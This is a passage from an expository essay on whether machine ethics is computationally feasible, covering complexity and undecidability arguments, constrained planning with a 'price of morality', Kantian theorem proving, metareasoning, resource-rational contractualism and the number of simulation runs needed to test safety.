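Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the designer will accept on new cases, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is higher than ε. With a million candidates, an ε of 1 percent and a δ of 5 percent, about 1,700 labelled examples are enough. Multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand would add only about 700 examples.

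This guarantee holds only if some rule on the list fits all the examples and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The formula also leaves out the work of finding the right rule, which for some kinds of rule is NP-hard even when there are few examples. Someone also has to judge all 1,700 examples correctly before the machine can learn from them.

### What worst-case results mean in practice

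Kanwal and colleagues chose a formula for how the amount of computation grows with breadth and horizon. Complexity results instead come from proofs about the problem itself, so better programming cannot overturn them. These results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, and P and NP differ, every exact method will be too slow on some inputs, but the proof does not show how often a machine would meet such inputs.

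Many hardness proofs use very artificial cases. To prove that the do-no-harm check is hard, Lindner and colleagues built a plan with one action for each variable in a logic puzzle. The plan ends with a harm that the machine could have avoided only by skipping a set of actions that corresponds to a solution of the puzzle. A hospital robot's plans are unlikely to look like this. Lindner and colleagues don't report running times for realistic plans, so their results don't show whether checking such plans would be slow.

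Some NP-hard problems can be solved even when they are large. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter.

A hard problem can also become easy when certain numbers in its input are small. Suppose a robot has 60 minutes and a list of 30 jobs, each of which takes a whole number of minutes and has a value. Choosing the jobs that fit and have the highest total value is NP-hard, and there are about a billion combinations. But the robot can go through the jobs one by one, recording the best total it could achieve in one minute, two minutes and so on up to 60. That takes about 1,800 entries. If the durations were in nanoseconds, the table would be too large to be practical. Stenseke notes that many NP-hard problems can be solved in a time that grows extremely fast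 with only one part of the input.

Conversely, a problem in P can take a robot too long to solve. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it needs more than 10³⁰ steps when n is 2. Even linear growth can be too much for a robot with a deadline. The e-puck could simulate about 30 actions before its next decision, so simulating 60 would have delayed that decision. Complexity classes also ignore constant multipliers, such as the sixfold increase in tokens when Zhao and colleagues required agents to check every digital action with a predictor.

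Stenseke's conclusion therefore depends on what "perfect" means. If P and NP differ, the proofs rule out a machine that finds the exactly optimal action in a reasonable time in every case it could meet, but not one that is optimal in nearly all the cases it actually meets. If human thought is a kind of computation, the same limits apply to people.

Stenseke concludes from this that moral thinking must be tractable for whoever does it (the Moral Tractability Thesis), so a theory that demands impossible calculations can't guide action. A utilitarian can accept this and still say, as later readers of Bentham did, that the theory defines which acts are right without giving a method for deciding. But a designer still has to give the machine such a method.

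### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes a claim that relies on the halting problem and doesn't depend on how fast computers are. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. If a checker always gave the right answer, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

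Passamonti's argument is about machines that learn their moral principles from examples. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all circumstances and within the time available.
2. Nobody can tell from a learned set of principles how the machine will handle a case it hasn't seen.
3. To guarantee that it will always reach a decision, we would need a separate "Moral Checking Machine", which Turing's proof rules out.
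4. So there is no such guarantee, and the machine isn't a moral agent.

The essay illustrates this with a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. Civilians gather around the target, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it carries out the strike because that was its last instruction, without having decided to kill anyone.

Step 3 is the weak point. Turing proved that no single checker can determine whether every program stops, but we can often prove that a particular program does. A program that examines 30 actions once each will stop after the thirtieth if each examination ends. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, and developers can limit how much text a language model writes before it must answer. Learned principles may make it impossible to predict which answer the machine will give, but they don't stop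 us from guaranteeing that it will give one.

A designer can also guarantee this for any decision program by adding a timer. For example, if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds, the timer stops the calculation and the drone aborts its mission. The outcome in Passamonti's story is disturbing because the drone's default is to strike, and the designer can choose a different default. A timer also fits step 1 better than a halting checker would, because a drone that was certain to decide eventually, but needed a year, would still decide too late.

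Passamonti could reply that running out of time isn't the same as making a decision. The essay says that an agent fails to act morally if it lets events take their course because it couldn't finish calculating. But someone can have good reasons to adopt a policy of aborting when in doubt, and people follow similar policies when they have no time to think. The essay also assumes, without evidence, that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue, but people sometimes freeze.

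A timer can guarantee that a machine answers in time, but not that its answer is good. Undecidability does limit how far designers can check the quality of the answers. According to Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result, no program can tell in every case whether another program always gives the right answers, even if we agree on what those are. Designers can respond by building machines that are simple enough to check, as Dennis and colleagues did when they verified their abstract consequence engine in all 65,536 cases. For a drone that has learned its principles from data, such a check may be possible in theory but far too large to carry out, so its designers could be certain that it would decide within two seconds without knowing whether it would spare the civilians.

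## Can rules, constraints and approximations make the evaluation affordable?

The proofs of intractability apply to a machine that calculates the best action anew before each action. Many consequentialists have never required this. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who point to the difficulty of the calculation confuse an account of what makes actions right with a procedure for deciding what to do. For example, the right dose of a drug is the one that does the patient the most good, but a nurse finds it by reading a chart.

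The philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea in 1981 by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned. At the critical level, which takes time and information, they work out which principles are best to have and what to do when principles conflict. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes Hare's view as indirect utilitarianism. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* makes the related point that people can accept a standard of rightness without consciously applying it to every decision.

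Designers can do the critical thinking before a machine starts work. In the ward, they could give the care robot the rule "stop for unsteady patients and pass steady ones". The robot then only has to recognize whether a patient is unsteady. But to show that the rule leads to good results, the designers would still need the fall rates with and without help, and a judgment about how bad a fall is compared with a delay.

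They also have to keep checking that the rule still helps. Suppose new handrails lower an unsteady patient's risk to 6 percent without help and 3 percent with it. Stopping then avoids an expected loss of (0.06 − 0.03) × 50 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 lost through the delay. The rule now makes things worse, and a robot that only follows it has no way to detect this.

A harder question is what the robot should do if it has time to calculate and finds that breaking the rule would be better. Hooker thinks consequentialists should recommend deciding mostly by rules, but warns that this can be problematic if they deny that rules help determine which acts are right, because someone could then follow the recommended rule and still act wrongly. Rule-consequentialists avoid this problem by judging acts by rules and rules by their results. Their critics reply that if doing good was the only reason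 for having a rule, it is odd to obey it when breaking it would do more good.

A designer who cares only about the results of each act may still want the robot to follow a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule gives the worse result in 50 of every 1,000 cases. The robot correctly identifies 45 of these by calculation, but it also wrongly judges the rule to be worse in 95 of the other 950. If each justified exception gains 1 and each mistaken one loses 1, a robot that trusts its calculations does worse by 50 than one that always follows the rule. If each justified exception gains 3 and each mistaken one still loses 1, the robot that trusts its calculations does better by 40.

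### Doing a task within limits

Designers can also use rules as limits on a plan and let the machine do its task as well as possible within them. In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, set out a general form for this, with three parts:

- The task model is a Markov decision process that covers the job and leaves out ethics.
- The ethical context holds the information that the limits need, such as a list of forbidden states.
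- The moral principle, ρ, accepts or rejects a whole policy, π, which specifies what the machine will do in every state.

The machine then solves

maximize V(π), subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the expected discounted value of doing the task. Svegliato and colleagues call the value lost to the limit the price of morality:

ψ = largest value over all states *s* of |V\*(s) − V_ρ(s)|

Here V\* is the value of the best policy without the limit, and V_ρ is the value of the best one that satisfies it.

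They tried three kinds of limit, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory. The first allows a policy only if it has no chance of entering a forbidden state. The second adds up penalties for neglected duties and requires the expected total to stay within a tolerance. The third allows an action in a state only if a moral exemplar took that action in that state in a recorded example.

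They tested these on a simulated car that had to cross a city quickly. It could drive at the speed limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

| Limit | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
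| Never speed | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Never speed, and go slowly when pedestrian traffic is heavy | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The unrestricted car always speeds, so a ban on speeding slows it down. A mile of highway takes 48 seconds at 75 miles per hour, 13 percent longer than the 42 seconds it takes at 85. On a city street, slowing from 35 to 25 miles per hour makes a mile take 40 percent longer. The delay on trip 2 is much larger when the car copies drivers who avoid highways and crowded places, because it takes a different route.

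Two of the rows are identical, although one constraint comes from a theory of commands and the other from virtue ethics. Under either constraint, the car drives at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The car's behavior here depends more on what the designer puts on the list than on which theory the list belongs to.

With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road, which uses up the tolerance, and then drives within the limits. A designer who intends the tolerance as a margin for unavoidable lapses may be surprised that the car uses it to save time.

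The price of morality measures only how much the limit worsens performance on the task, which in these tests is saving time. It doesn't count pedestrians who are spared because the car drives more slowly. A limit whose price of morality is 20 percent could easily have better results overall than no limit.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car obey a rule that allowed one minor violation on average. When the experts did this by setting duties and a tolerance, all their policies obeyed the rule and were as fast as it allowed. When they changed the car's rewards instead, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow, and the work took 45 minutes on average instead of 24. In principle, some penalty in the rewards would produce the same trade-off, but the experts had to find it by trial and error. A study of seven people and one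 task is weak evidence about how much time designers would save elsewhere.

A zero-probability limit works for speeding because the car controls its speed. If the designer forbade the state "a pedestrian is injured", almost any drive would have some chance of reaching it, so the car's only acceptable policy might be to stay parked. Svegliato and colleagues call a system with no acceptable policy unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design.

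The driving limits refer to speeds, roads and places, not directly to anyone's welfare. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein later added a moral community (those whose interests count) and new kinds of limit that depend on it. Kolker and colleagues' planner instead limits the cost of the task and looks for the least objectionable plan within that limit.

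### Less value or more computing

The price of morality is separate from the computing time that a limit adds. Svegliato and colleagues give the maximum number of operations needed to check one policy against each kind of limit. The table applies their formulas to a model of invented size, with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Depending on the kind of limit, there are 50 forbidden states, two duties, or 20 recorded examples of up to 30 steps each.

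| Limit | Formula | Operations | Price in the driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | 2 × states × actions × forbidden states | 1 million | 15–28% |
| Duties | 3 × states² × actions × duties + 1 | 60 million | 7–24% |
| Recorded examples | states × actions × (1 + 3 × steps × examples) | 18 million | 21–94% |

The duties take the most checking but reduced task performance the least. All three formulas are polynomial in the number of states, though that number can be enormous.

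A rule shrinks the search if the machine can apply it before predicting consequences. With 10 possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences. If a rule forbids three of the actions at every step, 117,649 remain. But a rule against any action with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a fall saves much less computation, because the machine has to forecast an action's effects before it can discard the action.

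Limits on a total are different because no single step breaks them. Without a deadline, the robot with 30 jobs in the previous section could do every job with a positive value. The 60-minute limit made its choice NP-hard. The tolerance for neglected duties is easier to handle, because it applies to the average over many trips and the car may choose some actions at random. If the limit had to hold on every trip, the car would need to keep track of the penalties so far, and an allowance of 9 in whole units would turn each state into ten. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that finding the best policy under limits of this kind is NP-hard if the car must always do the same thing in the same state.

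### Testing the form of an action

Another proposal is to test the principle behind an action instead of its results. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) presents a program that applies Kant's rule to act only on principles that everyone could follow. The program represents a principle, or maxim, as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. It prohibits a maxim that would stop achieving its goal if everyone acted on it. For example, if everyone who was short of cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, so false promises would no longer bring in money.

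The program uses a theorem prover, software that searches for formal proofs. Given suitable definitions, it proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The difference is that only the liar's goal requires someone to believe the false statement.

Singh argues that this avoids a "scaling challenge" that consequentialism faces. Calculating consequences takes more time and memory as an action affects more people, whereas the maxim has the same form whether the action affects one person or a million. The description does stay the same length. But to prove that lying is prohibited, the program also needs a forecast of how a whole society would behave, namely that if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe it.

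Unlike that forecast, others are controversial. If every robot follows the maxim "when a patient is unsteady, I will steady her so that fewer patients fall", whether the maxim defeats its own goal depends on whether patients who always get help grow weaker. A consequentialist robot would also need to know whether they do.

Forecasts also help determine which circumstances belong in the maxim. In Singh's example, a drone is choosing whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. To identify the hospital as relevant, it has to predict that shrapnel could reach the patients. Including an irrelevant circumstance can let a bad maxim pass the test. A man called John Doe could write his own name into a maxim about lying for money, and so few other people would act on it that the lies would still work. Singh acknowledges that choosing the relevant circumstances is an unsolved problem.

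A short description also doesn't guarantee a short proof. The program uses higher-order logic, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a statement in this logic has a proof. A machine that relied on it would therefore need a time limit and a default. Singh doesn't report computing times. The method could still save a lot of work where the background facts rarely change, as with lying and trust, because people can prepare those facts once and reuse them. A robot would then have to choose among the permissible actions some other way.

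### Looking less far and reusing answers

A machine that forecasts results can stop forecasting after a fixed number of steps. If the value of each step is bounded, discounting limits how much value the machine can miss. With a discount factor of 0.99, every 229 extra steps reduce that limit to about a tenth. Without discounting, there is no such limit. Designers often add a learned estimate of how good the last simulated state is, as chess programs do when they stop partway through a game. The machine's choice then depends on how accurate the estimate is for states like that one.

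Designers can also run a slow planner in advance and train a neural network to copy its choices. The network then picks actions almost instantly, but its mistakes can build up. If it has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 39 percent chance of making at least one in 50 steps. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the planner never reached, so the training examples don't cover it. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

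### When to stop thinking

A machine that simulates possible futures has to decide how many to try. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general answer in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and other work: treat each computation as an action, and choose it if it is worth more than it costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation, which is roughly

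value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computing

The improvement includes what the machine could gain by computing further after this step. Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning* that Russell and Wefald's theory gives no reason to compute when the loss from delay exceeds the gain, or when no result could change the choice.

Suppose a patient is sliding out of a chair. The care robot can call a nurse, which prevents a fall half the time, or try a new way of lifting the patient. It knows nothing about how often the lift works, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Preventing the fall is worth 1. The robot can simulate the lift, and each simulation costs 0.01 because of the delay. (The numbers are invented.)

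Both options now have an expected value of 0.5. One successful simulation would raise the estimate for the lift to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. The robot would lift after a success and call the nurse after a failure, for an average of ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.583. This gain of 0.083 over 0.5 is well above the value lost by running the simulation, so the robot should run it.

If the simulation succeeds, another success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, making lifting only as good as calling the nurse. One more simulation therefore can't improve the choice, so a robot that looks only one computation ahead will stop simulating and lift.

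But two failures in a row would lower the estimate to 2/5, and calling the nurse would then be better by 0.1. The chance of two failures is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so being able to switch to calling the nurse is worth 0.1/6, or 0.0167. The expected penalty for simulating is 0.0133, since the robot runs the second simulation only if the first one fails. So the robot should keep simulating, though the net gain is only about 0.0033.

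Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that this is a general weakness of looking one computation ahead, an approximation that Russell and Wefald had used. It never continues when stopping would be best, but it can stop too early. For choices like the robot's, between an option with a known success rate λ and one with an unknown rate, they also prove that the best policy runs at most

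λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations, where *c* is the cost of each. Here that is 0.25/0.01 − 3 = 22. If each simulation cost 0.001, the limit would be 247. Some other choices have no fixed maximum, because the evidence can stay evenly balanced for a long time, but the expected number is always finite.

Hay and colleagues also explain why choosing which actions to simulate differs from choosing which to try. Trying a bad action does harm, but simulating it usually takes no longer than simulating a good one. A robot should therefore sometimes simulate an action that looks poor, if a surprising result could change its choice.

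This method can also distinguish the two boxes in Chappell's example, because finding out more about the dangerous one could be worth a very long delay. But the robot can calculate that benefit only if its model includes the danger. If the model leaves out the possibility that the lift might injure the patient's shoulder, the robot will calculate that checking has no benefit.

Working out when to stop simulating also takes time. Hay and colleagues show that for choices like the robot's, this work grows with 1/c², where c is the value lost by running one simulation, so dividing c by ten multiplies the work by a hundred. For familiar kinds of choice, a designer can do the work in advance and store the results in a table.

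### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply similar reasoning to a different moral theory. Contractualists hold that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Getting everyone together to negotiate is usually impossible, so Levine and colleagues propose that a machine choose among less demanding substitutes. It can simulate the negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, use weights for people's welfare that were settled in an earlier negotiation, or follow an existing rule.

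In one version of the idea, the machine picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)

Each Δu is how much one of the N people gains from the arrangement the method leads to, compared with no agreement. C(m) is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The product makes sense only for arrangements that leave nobody worse off, because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

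Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would give Ann and Ben gains of 2 each and take 0.5 units of effort to apply, while a simulated negotiation would find an arrangement worth 3 to each and take 3 units of effort. When the stakes are lower, all the gains are half as large.

| Case | Rule | Simulated negotiation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Negotiation |
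| Low stakes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.25 − 3 = −0.75 | Rule |
| Low stakes, with Ann's utility scale tripled | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 6.75 − 3 = 3.75 | Negotiation |

The last row shows a problem with the formula. Nash's product is attractive partly because nobody has to compare Ann's utility scale with Ben's. Tripling her numbers doesn't change which arrangement has the highest product. But once the machine subtracts a cost, the scale affects which method it chooses, so the designer has to make the comparison between people that Nash's approach was meant to avoid.

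Levine and colleagues tested the idea with prompts for four language models. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. The prompts asked the model to answer quickly, reason from rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and negotiation based on the stakes and how unusual the case was.

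Reasoning from rules used few tokens but did badly on the hard cases. Simulated negotiation was almost always correct and used the most tokens. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two in accuracy and token use. It helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. Asking for a quick answer used the fewest tokens and was reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

The researchers set the correct answers by asking what the people affected would agree to, so a prompt that tells a model to simulate an agreement is likely to score well. The result doesn't show that the answers are morally right. Half the cases were hard, but the proportion might be far smaller in an office, which would make rules look better. The two kinds of mistake also differ in danger, because an agent that wrongly imagines its colleague's consent opens the file, whereas one that wrongly follows a rule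 leaves it closed.

### Do people choose their methods this way?

The proposal builds on a theory of human moral thinking from *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024). Wu, Ren and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions in *Resource-rational moral judgment*. They asked 200 people to rate actions from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). In one story, a doctor could treat the first patient in line or someone with worse symptoms. When everyone's condition was more serious, the average rating for treating the first in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0, and the rating for treating someone else rose from 4.2 to 5.4.

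In the other story, a stranger offers Hank money to paint his neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. Raising the offer from $50,000 to $5 million increased the rating for accepting from 4.4 to 5.3. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction in the doctor story, but when asked whom to treat first, it always followed the rule. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect in either story. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

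The human ratings fit the theory, but they don't measure how hard anyone thought. People might have weighed the consequences in every version and cared more when the stakes were higher.

Two 2026 commentaries on the theory raise problems that also apply to machines. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory can't easily explain many people's judgments about beings who can't take part in a bargain. A machine that simulates an agreement among the people present would leave these beings out unless someone gave them a representative. In *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in moral views led to lasting disagreement. In such a case, a simulated negotiation might reach an agreement that real people never would.

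*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that computing capacity alone doesn't explain which method people use. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, prefer a modified version of resource-rational contractualism for AI, centred on impartial deliberation. A designer could accept these criticisms of the psychology and still want a machine to put more effort into decisions with higher stakes.

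### What it takes to check an approximation

To measure how much value an approximation loses, a designer needs the exact answer to compare it with. Kanwal and colleagues' network had only five users, so they could calculate that the short-sighted moderation planner lost 0.32. When a problem is too large for the machine to solve exactly, the designer can instead run the approximate policy many times in a simulator and count how often it causes harm.

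Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of independent runs that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. Estimating a probability of harm to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence means setting ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, which gives n = 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs.

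The bound holds whatever the true probability is, so it can require more runs than necessary. If the designer knows that the chance of harm is around 5 percent, about 1,800 runs are usually enough. But an error of 0.01 is too large for rare harms, since it can't distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

When no run causes harm, a different calculation applies. If the true chance of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 runs and a *p* of 0.1 percent, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 3,000 harmless runs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 such decisions a day would cause harm once a day on average. For *n* harmless runs, the limit is about 3/n. If one of the 3,000 runs does cause harm, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent.

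Designers have to do this kind of checking before the robot starts work, because the robot can't do it while it decides. The e-puck's simulator could run about 30 ten-second futures in the half second available. If those futures had varied at random, an estimate from 30 runs of a single action could have been off by up to 25 percentage points under Hoeffding's bound, and 18,400 runs would have taken about five minutes.

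This favours rules, because the designers can check a rule once and the robot can apply it thousands of times. But a rule that is safe on average may be dangerous in some kinds of situation. To be 95 percent confident that a rule meets the same standard in every one of 1,000 kinds of situation, the designers need about 53,000 runs of each kind under the bound, or 53 million in total.

These figures cover only the error from using a limited number of runs and assume that the simulator is right. In the corridor test, the simulated robot was in danger 0.3 percent of the time, but the real robot was in danger 2.0 percent of the time. More simulated runs would only have made the estimate of the simulator's 0.3 percent more precise.
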